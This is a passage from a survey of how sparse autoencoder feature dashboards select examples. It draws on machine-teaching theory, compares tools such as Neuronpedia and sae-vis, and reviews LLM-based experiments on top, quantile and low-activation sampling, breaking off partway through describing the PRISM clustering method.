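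The rule can select surprising examples. In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) rewrite it as the probability of an example under the target divided by its average probability under everything the learner considers possible. An example scores badly if it is likely under the target but just as likely under the alternatives. They tested this on 1,000 film synopses and a topic model, a program that had sorted the words in the synopses into 16 topics. The best synopsis for teaching the topic about war was that of *Apocalypse Now*. The two synopses with the highest ordinary likelihood were of dramas unrelated to war.

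In simulations, a program learned three topics more accurately from a few documents chosen for teaching than from the same number of random ones, but by four documents the results were about the same. Selection should therefore matter most when a page shows only a few examples, although random examples do as well this soon only if no topic is rare. The simulated learner also matched the teacher's assumptions exactly, which is the best case for the method.

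### What the reader assumes about the selection

A reader's conclusions also depend on how they think someone chose the examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three possibilities. In weak sampling, somebody picks items at random from everything and then labels them. In strong sampling, somebody picks at random from the members of the category only. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks examples in order to help:

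P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

Here d is the set of examples, h is the concept, and α controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful sets. The learner uses P_teacher to interpret the examples, so the teacher and learner each reason about the other.

What a reader infers from the three top examples depends on how they think the examples were chosen. Suppose there is one text at each whole-number score up to 100. A reader who takes 98, 99 and 100 for a random sample of the active texts will conclude that probably few texts are active, since three such high scores would otherwise be unlikely. With a threshold of 98, only three texts are active, so these three are the only possible sample. With a threshold of 63, 38 texts are active and there are 8,436 possible samples of three. But a reader who knows that these are the strongest examples will expect the same three texts at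 any threshold up to 98.

| What the reader believes about the examples | Belief in a threshold of 98 | Belief in a threshold of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| a random sample of the active texts | 67% | 0.008% |
| the three strongest active texts | 1% | 1% |

A reader who assumes the examples are representative is confident but wrong, while one who knows they are extremes is rightly unsure. A reader who believes a helpful teacher picked them to show the extent of the feature would be even more confident that 98 is the lowest active score, since such a teacher would have included that score.

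People adjust their conclusions in this way. In one of Shafto and colleagues' experiments, 84 people saw three lines from a category and rated how likely lines of other lengths were to belong to it. Some heard that a previous participant had picked the three lines to teach the category, and others that the lines were a random sample. People who believed the sample was random accepted a wider range of lengths, however the lines had actually been chosen. The experiment didn't include a group who knew they were seeing extremes, so the figures for the threshold remain a prediction.

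In another experiment, participants with no training in machine teaching taught a hidden rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. They tended to mark points near its boundary. After correcting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band closest to the edge.

### Teaching a concept that nobody can state

A dashboard's builder can measure a feature but can't state the concept. Zhu and colleagues explicitly include teachers who know how the target behaves but have no concise description of it, and they let the risk be the learner's error on a set of test cases. For a feature, this could be the reader's error in predicting activations on texts not shown on the page.

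A builder who doesn't know the threshold can also find teaching examples by measuring. Goldman and Kearns point out that any series of yes-or-no measurements that identifies a concept is a teaching sequence for it. With 100 possible thresholds, repeatedly halving the range finds the right one in at most seven measurements, which will include the inactive 62 and the active 63. The builder can then discard the rest.

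This works because the builder knows that the feature depends on the score. Nobody can list all the concepts that a real feature might represent, or the properties it might depend on. A partial solution is to collect several candidate labels and show texts that fit some of them but not others. The Gemma 2 feature with three different labels on Neuronpedia would suit this approach. If a text contains a doubled percent sign but not the word "Gibbs", the feature's activation on it will count against at least one of the labels. This method can eliminate bad labels, but it can't supply a good one that nobody has proposed.

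Many features also have no sharp boundary. If activation rises gradually from zero, the difference between 62 and 63 may be too small to matter, and the examples should teach the whole curve. Suppose that activation rises in a straight line from zero at a score of 62.5 to 37.5 at a score of 100. Two active texts are enough to determine the line, but their scores should be far apart. If a reader overestimates the lower activation by 0.5, they will place the start of the line at 50 using texts that score 98 and 100, but at about 62 using texts that score 70 and 100. This supports showing several levels of activation, and people seem to choose examples in a similar way. When Shafto and colleagues asked participants to teach a range of line lengths with three examples, nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one.

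### When the learner model is wrong

The builder doesn't know what the reader believes beforehand. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* that moderate mistakes about this do limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of each prior probability is between half and one and a half times the true value, the learner's error is at most three times what the teacher was aiming for. The bound doesn't cover a reader who has never thought of the right concept, because that reader's prior probability for it is zero and any positive estimate falls outside the range. This may be common with features.

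Mistakes about how fast the reader learns are more dangerous. In Devidze and colleagues' model, each contradiction multiplies the learner's belief in a concept by 1 − η. With η = 1, one contradiction eliminates the concept, so the texts scoring 62 and 63 are enough. With η = 0.5, those two texts only halve the belief in each of the 99 wrong thresholds, and the reader gives the right one a probability of 2%. Showing the pair ten times would raise it to 91%. Devidze and colleagues show that for any given mistake about η, the learner can end up wrong at least half the time in some cases. They found that the main cause in practice was stopping too early, and they suggest measuring the learner's progress to decide when to stop.

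A learner model can also omit a habit that affects what people learn from examples. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people to teach three short patterns of coloured beads with a single necklace. Other people recovered more of the patterns from these necklaces than from ones chosen by a pedagogical sampling model. The human teachers tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left, as if they expected learners to read the necklace like text. The standard model did not include this assumption. Dashboard readers may have similar habits, such as settling on a label after the first few snippets.

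One safeguard, which Shafto and colleagues recommend, is to choose among all the sets that work well for the assumed learner instead of only the single best one, which may depend on details of the learner model that are wrong. Another is to use a language model as the assumed learner in place of equations. The builder would give it a candidate set of snippets with their activations, ask it to predict the feature's activation on other texts, and keep the set that led to the best predictions. If a language model will also write the feature's label, the builder can use the same model for both tasks, which removes the mismatch between the assumed and actual learner.

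When the examples are meant for human readers, the language model is only a stand-in for them. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) used a similar stand-in for image classification in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, simulating the human learner with a neural network and selecting examples that helped people predict a classifier's decisions. However, *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a language model playing a beginner can remain too competent because of its pre-training. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such simulations are valid only if the designer specifies what the student knows and how it learns. A model that easily recognises Scheme code might do well with a set of snippets that would baffle most people.

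Greedy selection also takes a lot of computation. Choosing 10 snippets from a pool of 50 takes 455 simulated readings per feature, or about 15 billion for an SAE with 34 million features, so it is realistic only for features that somebody particularly wants to understand. Asking a language model to pick the teaching set directly would take far less computation, but the model might just pick the most striking snippets. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) uses a test that could be adapted to check for this. A model is given a network of paths with rewards and the route a learner took through it, and chooses one connection to teach. A shortcut based on rewards gives the best lesson in some networks and a much worse one in others, so the test separates models that use the shortcut from those that account for what the learner needs. An equivalent test for dashboards would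 use a set of features whose top examples are known to mislead.

With human readers, the builder can also check the learner model directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher show a few examples, ask the student to predict a new case, and use the answer to update its model of the student. A dashboard could do the same by hiding the activation on some snippets until the reader guesses it, then choosing the next snippet based on the mistake. A fixed page shows every reader the same examples, and Zhu and colleagues note that one set generally can't teach every student perfectly. Its builder must therefore decide whether to optimise for the average reader or the worst-performing one.

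## What current dashboards display and what they leave out

Dashboards choose examples mostly by how strongly each one activates the feature. Some also include examples with weaker activations or let readers test their own text, but the public tools offer almost nothing resembling a near miss and don't sort examples by meaning.

### From image patches to feature pages

The practice of showing top examples is older than SAEs. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus took a sample of units in an image classifier and published the nine image patches that activated each one most strongly. OpenAI Microscope, a website launched in 2020, showed top images for whole layers of several vision models. It also displayed synthetic images that a program had adjusted to activate each unit as much as possible. These are even more extreme than the top examples from the dataset.

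Anthropic's researchers adapted the format to language-model features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed each feature's top examples first, then random examples from lower activation intervals. Templeton and colleagues kept this arrangement in 2024, and other researchers copied it. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters looked at each feature's top 20 examples and a random selection from lower activation ranges. According to the paper, the raters might have missed more abstract features, which are hard to spot on a dashboard.

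### What the tools show

Much of today's dashboard software is modelled on Anthropic's pages. Callum McDougall built the sae-vis library to make similar dashboards, according to the *sae-vis announcement post*. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* extends sae-vis and also prepares data for Neuronpedia. Stanford NLP's *Concept* pages, which accompany the AxBench benchmark, also list top activations and show a series of numbered bands.

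Other tools are simpler. *Tiny Activation Dashboard* shows activations on the reader's own text or on precomputed examples. The saev tool for vision models, documented on samuelstevens.me, finds the image patches with the highest activations and shows the full images with a heatmap. A Google PAIR explainer shows a feature's top activations when the reader hovers over it.

| Principle | Anthropic's pages | Neuronpedia | *SAEDashboard* and sae-vis | Stanford NLP | *Tiny Activation Dashboard* | saev |
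|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | yes | yes | yes | yes | if supplied | yes |
| Lower bands | yes | – | modelled on Anthropic's | yes | if supplied | – |
| Removal of duplicates | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Grouping by meaning | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Inactive examples | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reader's own text | – | yes | separate view in sae-vis | – | yes | – |
| Links to training data | – | names the corpus only | – | – | – | – |

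A dash means that the tool's public pages don't describe the function, although its code may still offer it.

Lower bands can make a reader doubt a label. One Stanford NLP page is labeled "words related to the usage of items or concepts in context", but its bands include Python scripts, a question about the motto of a fictional noble house, and an arithmetic problem about goldfish tanks. Either the label is too vague to be useful or the feature has no single meaning. The page for the word "super" is much clearer, with top examples such as "super talented players" and "super atmosphere".

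Text dashboards show some inactive tokens, because each snippet includes the words around the active one. If "talented" has no colour in "super talented players", the reader can rule it out as the cause. But dashboards leave out the most useful inactive texts. The sentence about the late Mr Harris, for example, couldn't appear among the examples for the lateness feature, because no token in it activates the feature.

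Neuronpedia partly makes up for this by letting readers test a feature on their own text. It can also take a text and return the features most active on it, overall or for each token. The sae-vis library similarly lists the top features for one prompt. Live testing makes it easy to try a near miss, but the reader has to think of one first. Someone who has decided after three snippets that a feature responds to "transport delays" has little reason to test a sentence about swallows.

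One research display comes closer to showing near misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), each dashboard pairs four activating texts with four texts that a language model generated to activate the same feature. Eight of the features had automatic interpretability scores above 0.9, yet the generated texts failed to activate them. These features would have looked well understood if the dashboards had shown only the activating texts. For three of the eight, however, the generated texts may have failed because they began immediately with the words meant to activate the feature, so the apparent interpretation was not necessarily wrong.

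An inventory of tools can show that a page leaves out near misses, but not that the omission misleads anyone. Experienced readers may already distrust top examples and test their own sentences. Conversely, a page may include lower activation bands that nobody scrolls down to read. To find out whether a display works, researchers have to ask readers to predict something from it.

### How papers from 2026 choose examples

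Research papers usually give their selection rules in more detail than the tools do. The simplest recent rule takes only the strongest examples. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the 50 image patches that activated each feature most strongly, out of roughly 49,000 in the test set. Sharma also used strength to choose which features to inspect, taking the 100 with the highest average activation on those patches.

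Fifty examples are enough to reveal some secondary patterns. For example, one feature responded mainly to the fairings on aircraft wings but sometimes to other parts of the fuselage. But the examples are ranked by patch, so a single photograph can supply several of them.

*SAEVerbalizer* also takes the strongest examples, up to 12 of them, after removing exact duplicates. Two other papers add weaker ones:

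- Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, give a language model the top five contexts and five random others. They found that the top contexts were often so similar that the model described their shared wording instead of the feature's more general function.
- Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the non-zero activations.

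These rules produce quite different pages. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, and its activations follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that most are weak and the strongest is close to 10. The examples would then have roughly these activations:

| Recipe | Examples | Activations shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 50 strongest | all above 5.3 |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | 12 strongest | all above 6.7 |
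| Zhuo and colleagues | 5 strongest, 5 random | five above 7.6, the rest mostly below 1.4 |
| Delisle and Tan | 10 strongest, 5 from each quartile | ten above 6.9, fifteen below 1.4, five usually between 1.4 and 5 |

The last two recipes usually show no examples between half the maximum activation and the top examples. The chance that their random examples include one in this range is only about 3% for Zhuo and colleagues' recipe and 11% for Delisle and Tan's. Templeton and colleagues' evenly spaced bands would fill this gap, because they divide the range of activation instead of the number of examples. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the gap could be where the examples change from references to the bridge to other landmarks.

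Evenly spaced bands have the opposite drawback of overrepresenting rare, strong activations. With four bands from 0 to 10, the lowest would contain 92% of the active tokens but supply only a quarter of the examples. Quartiles show more accurately what the feature usually responds to. Learning how each choice affects readers would require testing.

Adding random examples is also an unreliable way to find unusual ones. If a tenth of a feature's activations have a different meaning from the rest, five random contexts will miss that meaning 59% of the time. A method for selecting criticisms would target it directly.

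These papers use inactive texts mostly to test explanations after a language model has written them. Delisle and Tan test each explanation on up to 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 harder ones, in which a feature with a similar direction is active but the feature under study is not. The harder examples resemble near misses, but Delisle and Tan never show them to the model that writes the explanation.

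Neuronpedia similarly tests labels on a wider range of examples than it uses to write them. Its *np_max-act* method gives the labelling model only the top activating tokens and texts, with a window of 24 tokens around the strongest activation. Its *eleuther_fuzz* score tests the finished label on examples from different quantiles and on inactive texts. A bad label may therefore get a low score, but the labelling model doesn't get the examples that might have prevented the mistake. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises the related concern that automatic labels may hide how much a feature's activation depends on context.

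### One neuron in four corpora

All of these rules select from a particular corpus, and examples from a different corpus can suggest a different meaning for the same feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and, for each of 25 neurons, compared the ten sentences in each corpus that activated it most.

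Neuron 221 seemed to represent a different concept in each corpus. A researcher with only one corpus would have seen a clear theme and had no reason to doubt it. The 25 neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrowness of common corpora, each of which covers only a small part of the sentences that English allows. A narrow corpus could mislead someone labeling the lateness feature, for example. The top examples might all be delayed trains on a travel forum, late swallows in a naturalist's diaries, or overdue books in a library's correspondence. Each set would look coherent but suggest too narrow a label, and more examples from the same corpus wouldn't help.

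The illusion also occurred for linear combinations of neurons, so the result is relevant to SAE features, which are directions too. But it doesn't show how often SAE features have the same problem. SAEs are trained to find directions that are active on few inputs, and these may have more consistent meanings than BERT's neurons.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that help predict one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than other neurons. It also uses the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and finds that each set of top prompts comes from at least two of them. This is a weak test, and the paper accepts that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations occurred in only one kind of text. A dashboard could easily add the same check by printing the source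 of each snippet, so that a reader would notice if all 20 came from the same one.

### Corpora behind SAE dashboards

Neuronpedia's dashboards draw on different kinds of text. One page for GPT-2 uses OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that the SAE was also trained on. A page for Gemma 2 27B uses the Pile, while one for Gemma 3 27B uses two collections of chatbot conversations. Chat data is a sensible choice for a model trained to hold conversations, but it makes comparisons between models harder. If similar features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have different top examples, the difference may come from the corpora.

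When a page shows a fixed number of top examples, a larger corpus also makes it less representative, although it provides more material for the lower bands. The GPT-2 and Gemma 2 pages draw on about 3.1 million tokens each, and the Gemma 3 page on about 122 million. A feature active on one token in 20,000 would have about 160 activations in the smaller corpus and 6,100 in the larger one. The top ten would therefore be the strongest 6% in the smaller corpus and the strongest 0.2% in the larger one.

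Some features may barely appear in the wrong corpus. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 5% of the features in an SAE with about 131,000 features never fired on a sample of one web corpus. On the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, even though the passages were shorter. The paper also found signs that this SAE had learned more features specific to its training data than a smaller one with about 16,000 features. A feature that fires a few times in an unrepresentative corpus is more likely to get a misleading label than one that never fires, because a page with no examples makes the problem obvious.

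*SAEVerbalizer* reports the closest thing to a later audit of SAE features, a manual inspection of 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the top examples on Neuronpedia were too varied to reveal a coherent pattern. Of the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the full sample) and inaccurate for 22.

In BERT, the top sentences looked more coherent than the neurons were, whereas here most features' top examples didn't look coherent. This problem is less deceptive because the reader can see it. But the 23 accurate labels aren't necessarily reliable, since the team judged them against the top examples. A label that was too narrow because the corpus was too narrow would still have counted as accurate.

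The figures also come from one layer of one model, and the examples come from conversations in several languages, so the figures may not apply to other SAEs. Nobody appears to have repeated the BERT comparison on SAE features by running the same features on several corpora and comparing their top examples. That experiment would only require running the model and SAE over each corpus, without any new training.

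## Tests of sampling and contrast with a language model as reader

To compare ways of choosing examples, researchers give a reader examples of a feature and test how well the reader predicts the feature's activity on new inputs. Most of these tests use a language model as the reader, because a model can work through hundreds of features cheaply. With text, examples from the whole range of activation work slightly better than only those that activate the feature most strongly. With images, adding examples that barely activate the feature has helped considerably more.

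### From examples to a score

A widely copied version of the test comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, released in 2024 and published in 2025). It uses two models, an explainer and a scorer. The explainer reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with markers around the active tokens and a list of their activations, and writes a short description of what the snippets have in common. The scorer uses this description to predict which snippets in a new set activate the feature. It never sees the original examples, so they can help only by improving the description.

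The predictions take two main forms:

- In *detection*, the scorer decides whether each snippet activates the feature anywhere.
- In *fuzzing*, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

Each score is the proportion of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Suppose the explainer has labeled the lateness feature "transport delays". In detection, the scorer would correctly accept a new snippet about a late bus but wrongly reject one about an overdue library book. In fuzzing, it might see one snippet with "late" marked and another with "bus" marked, and it should accept only the first.

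A description can do well on one score and badly on the other. The explainer described one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. Its fuzzing score was 0.90, because marked tokens such as "is needed" fit the description. Its detection score was only 0.43, because many sentences that don't activate the feature also contain linking verbs.

Paulo and colleagues also compute an *embedding* score. A separate model turns the description and the snippets into vectors, and the score is the probability that a random active snippet lies closer to the description than a random inactive one. An older method, simulation, predicts the activation of every token. They estimate that one version of simulation costs $18,700 per 100,000 features, compared with $676 for fuzzing and $588 for detection with the same scorer.

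### Top, random and quantile samples

The team compared three ways of choosing the explainer's snippets, using an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The test for each feature had 100 active snippets, ten from each tenth (decile) of its activations, and 100 random inactive ones. These are the median scores:

| Snippets given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
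|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Examples from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and quantile sampling give similar results, as expected, because each quantile contains the same number of active snippets. Quantile sampling is therefore random sampling with less chance variation. The comparison did not include Templeton and colleagues' evenly spaced bands, which show many more strong activations.

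The advantage over top examples is small compared with the differences between features. With quantile sampling, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The number of snippets mattered about as much as their source. Fuzzing scores rose from 0.73 with 10 snippets to 0.74 with 20 and 0.76 with 40, then fell to 0.75 with 60. The explainer mattered more. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered the fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70.

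Top examples produced narrower descriptions. With these descriptions, the scorer rejected inactive snippets more accurately but missed more of the active ones, especially in the lower deciles. Of the three scores, only the embedding score is higher with top examples. This may be because it compares the description with the whole snippet, so a description that names a definite topic has an advantage even if it fits fewer of the active tokens.

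### The buffer and food features

The medians also hide large effects on individual features, in both directions. Paulo and colleagues give two opposite cases:

| Feature | Snippets | Description, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | top | something that separates, shields or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer | whole range | separation or cushioning; also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
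| Food | top | food, or events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | whole range | words near prepositions, articles and terms for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The first feature seems to depend on the letters "buff" as much as on any meaning. Its top examples all concerned buffers, so they gave the explainer no evidence that the feature also responds to the television character.

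The result for the food feature is harder to explain. With the food description, the scorer got 178 of 200 detection answers right on a test that drew equally on all ten deciles. Even if it made no mistakes on the inactive snippets, it must have recognised at least 78 of the 100 active ones. Food was therefore common even among the weak activations, so a broad sample was not mostly noise, and the explainer overlooked food when the snippets were more varied.

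This suggests keeping the broad sample but making it easier to read, perhaps by putting the strongest snippets first. Another option is to write one description from each sample and keep the one that scores higher, which would have worked for both features. The chosen description would then need to be scored again on new test snippets, because picking the higher of two noisy scores exaggerates how good the description is.

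### Whether later work changes the picture

Some recent papers have adopted quantile sampling without retesting it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives its explainer 40 quantile-sampled examples. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a group of inactive documents to what the explainer reads, and its scorer predicts which activation band each new document came from. *SAGE* (2025) replaces the fixed set of examples with a model that proposes several explanations and tests them on the SAE.

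Nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison on a similar scale. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* relies almost entirely on Paulo and colleagues when it reviews the effects of example selection. Its own experiments, however, give reasons to be careful with individual scores. For each feature, the study drew ten snippets at random from the top 100, had a model write and score a description, and repeated this five times. Lasting differences between features accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores in one language model and 7% in another. For fuzzing, they accounted for 35% and 16%.

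A feature that looks well explained after one draw may therefore look badly explained after the next. Some of this variation comes from the short test, which had at most 20 snippets per feature. If the true accuracy were 0.7, chance alone would move the score by about 0.10 on 20 snippets, compared with 0.03 on the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used. Their medians across hundreds of features are also more reliable than any single result. The buffer and food features are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

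Fuzzing scores are also less dependable than detection scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, merely rewording a description changed which features scored well on fuzzing, while detection scores barely changed. The advantage of broad sampling is therefore larger on the less dependable score, at 0.04 on fuzzing compared with 0.02 on detection.

An experiment in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) helps to explain why top examples lead to narrow descriptions. A Llama model saw five snippets that all activated the same feature, four from one activation decile and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 51% of the time when four snippets came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, but only about 13% of the time when the deciles were reversed. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Top examples apparently resemble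 each other closely enough for a weak one to stand out, while weak examples may vary so much that one of them looks odder than the strong one.

### Adding low-activation and edited images

The comparisons of text samples changed only which active examples the reader saw. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of showing the reader images with low activation. They trained SAEs on two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and used GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, as the reader. Given examples for a feature, the reader predicted which of two new images would activate the feature more.

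The pairs were deliberately difficult. According to the image model's own representations, the two images were more alike than 99% of random pairs, yet the feature's activation on one was less than 15% of its activation on the other. Guessing would give 50%. The results for DINOv3 were as follows, where NABirds and CUB contain photographs of birds, Cars contains cars, and ImageNet covers a much wider range of subjects:

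| What the reader received | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description based on top images | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top, low-activation and edited images | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

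Low-activation images helped with both image models on all four datasets. They added between 3.9 and 6.9 percentage points for birds and cars, but only about 2 for ImageNet. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the test easier to begin with. The low-activation images may also be less informative there. A bird photograph that doesn't activate a feature for white tails still shows a bird, so it is almost a near miss, whereas an ImageNet photograph that doesn't activate it could show a bus. If this is right, deliberately chosen near misses should help more than arbitrary low-activation images.

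The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of contrast. The low-activation images gave the reader more material, and no condition added the same number of extra top images instead. The low-activation images also gave the reader examples of the comparison that the test required. But extra material alone probably doesn't explain a gain of 6 or 7 points, since quadrupling the number of text snippets raised Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing score by only 0.03.

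The team made the edited images by lowering or raising the feature inside the image model and using a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. For one feature, the top and low-activation images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted the tail's pose or the bird being in flight. Raising the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature responded to colour.

These edits improved on the combination of top and low-activation images in seven of the eight tests, by at most 1.8 points. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Each figure comes from 5,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so that drop could be chance. The drop from 74.7% to 71.4% when edits accompanied only the top images is too large to attribute to chance. When the team ran the edited images back through the image model, the feature's activation had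 moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

The experiment also shows that a written description can lose useful information from the images. In a smaller run on 200 NABirds features, the reader did about equally well with top images (63.4%) and with a sentence based on them (62.9%). With all three kinds of image, it reached 72.9%, but a sentence based on the same images gave only 67.1%. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports a similar result with text: a model was less successful at writing new snippets that would activate a feature when it was given an automatic description along with the examples. Paulo and colleagues' test passes everything through a short description, so it may underestimate how much a varied set of examples could help someone who sees the examples directly.

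### How the test inputs shape the result

The case for broad sampling depends partly on which activations the test covers. Paulo and colleagues drew the test snippets that activate the feature equally from every decile, and quantile sampling chooses the snippets shown to the explainer in the same way. They note that the weakness of top examples would not have appeared if they had tested only on the strongest activations. Someone who thinks weak activations are mostly noise could reasonably prefer that test and reach the opposite conclusion.

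The proportion of inactive snippets matters too. Take two invented descriptions with the same detection scores as the medians for top and quantile sampling:

| Description | Active snippets accepted | Inactive snippets rejected | Score on a half-active test | False alarms per million ordinary snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50% | 94% | 0.72 | about 60,000 |
| Broad | 60% | 88% | 0.74 | about 120,000 |

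If the feature is active on one snippet in 1,000, a million snippets include 1,000 active ones. A reader using the broad description finds 600 of them, compared with 500 using the narrow one, but also gets 60,000 more false alarms. Which description is better depends on whether the reader wants to recognise most of what activates the feature or to search a corpus for it.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show the same problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. If the test uses only images that activate the neuron, "animal" scores as well as "pet". If the test uses only images that fit the description, "dog" scores as well as "pet". To single out "pet", a score has to penalise both descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow. One such score is the number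 of images that fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on descriptions deliberately made too narrow or too broad. Only five reliably fell for both kinds of description, and AUC, the formula behind Paulo and colleagues' embedding score, was not one of them. Some scores used for images barely change with the choice of examples. When Gu and colleagues used CLIP, a model that compares text with pictures, to measure how well descriptions matched images, the result stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 whichever examples the descriptions came from.

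Random inactive snippets are also an easy test. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts would require harder inactive examples, because the word rarely appears in random ones. Writing new text to fit a label is another way to expose one that is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia had labeled as web development instructions, and the new texts didn't activate it at all. The feature responded to the programming language Dart. The original label might have scored well in detection, since few random snippets contain web development instructions.

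Features that score well but don't respond to similar new text seem to be a minority. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 1,347 features had automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, and 82 of them stayed inactive on at least half of the texts written to resemble the examples that activated them.

### What a model reader can stand in for

These results apply directly when a language model will label the features. For a dashboard that people read, the model is a substitute for the reader. It seems a fair one on average, since descriptions that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as Llama's. But people and models may still benefit from different examples. Llama's descriptions improved until it had about 40 snippets, while a person may settle on an idea after five, in which case the order of the snippets could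 matter more than the sampling rule.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) raises a different concern, that language models now both write and grade the descriptions. The measured activations provide some protection, because a plausible description still scores low if it predicts them badly. But two copies of one model might interpret a vague phrase such as "formal tone" in the same peculiar way, and the description would then work for them but not for a person. Delisle and Tan reduce this risk by having a Qwen model and a Mistral model test each other's descriptions, though the two models may still share habits that human readers don't have.

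## Grouping the examples of features with several meanings

A broad sample of snippets can be harder to summarise than a narrow one, as with the food feature. Grouping the snippets keeps the variety but lets the reader look at one kind at a time. This should help most with polysemantic features, because examples of a second meaning may never appear near the top of a ranked list.

### How a ranked list hides a second meaning

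A second meaning may be missing from the top examples because it activates the feature less strongly. If activations run from 7 to 9 on texts of kind A and from 4 to 6 on texts of kind B, every A text ranks above every B text, and there may be thousands of A texts. B may also be missing because it is rare. If both kinds activate the feature equally strongly but A is 50 times as common, the top 20 examples have a 67% chance of containing no B, and the reader would need about 150 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

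Few people will read 150 snippets for one feature, but a program can sort them into groups and show a few from each. If each group matches one meaning, B gets as much space as A, whereas MMD-critic's prototypes would mostly preserve the 50:1 proportion. Grouping can't reveal B, though, if its snippets all activate the feature too weakly to be collected in the first place.

The idea of grouping examples comes from work on vision. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune studied the output neurons of an image classifier, such as the one for "grocery store". They took about 1,300 training images of each class, reduced the network's internal code for each image to a point on a plane, and divided the points into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre and used the result as the starting point for a synthetic image that activates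 the neuron. Earlier methods started from random noise and tended to mix different kinds of scene in one image. For the grocery-store neuron, the new method produced separate images of rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front viewed from the car park.

### PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, apply grouping to language models. Their method has four steps:

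1. Run a web corpus through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced by rank, from the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a text-embedding model, and sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with five centres, assigns each excerpt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats.
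3. Show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts in each cluster with the highest average activation, with brackets around the most active tokens, and ask for a short label.
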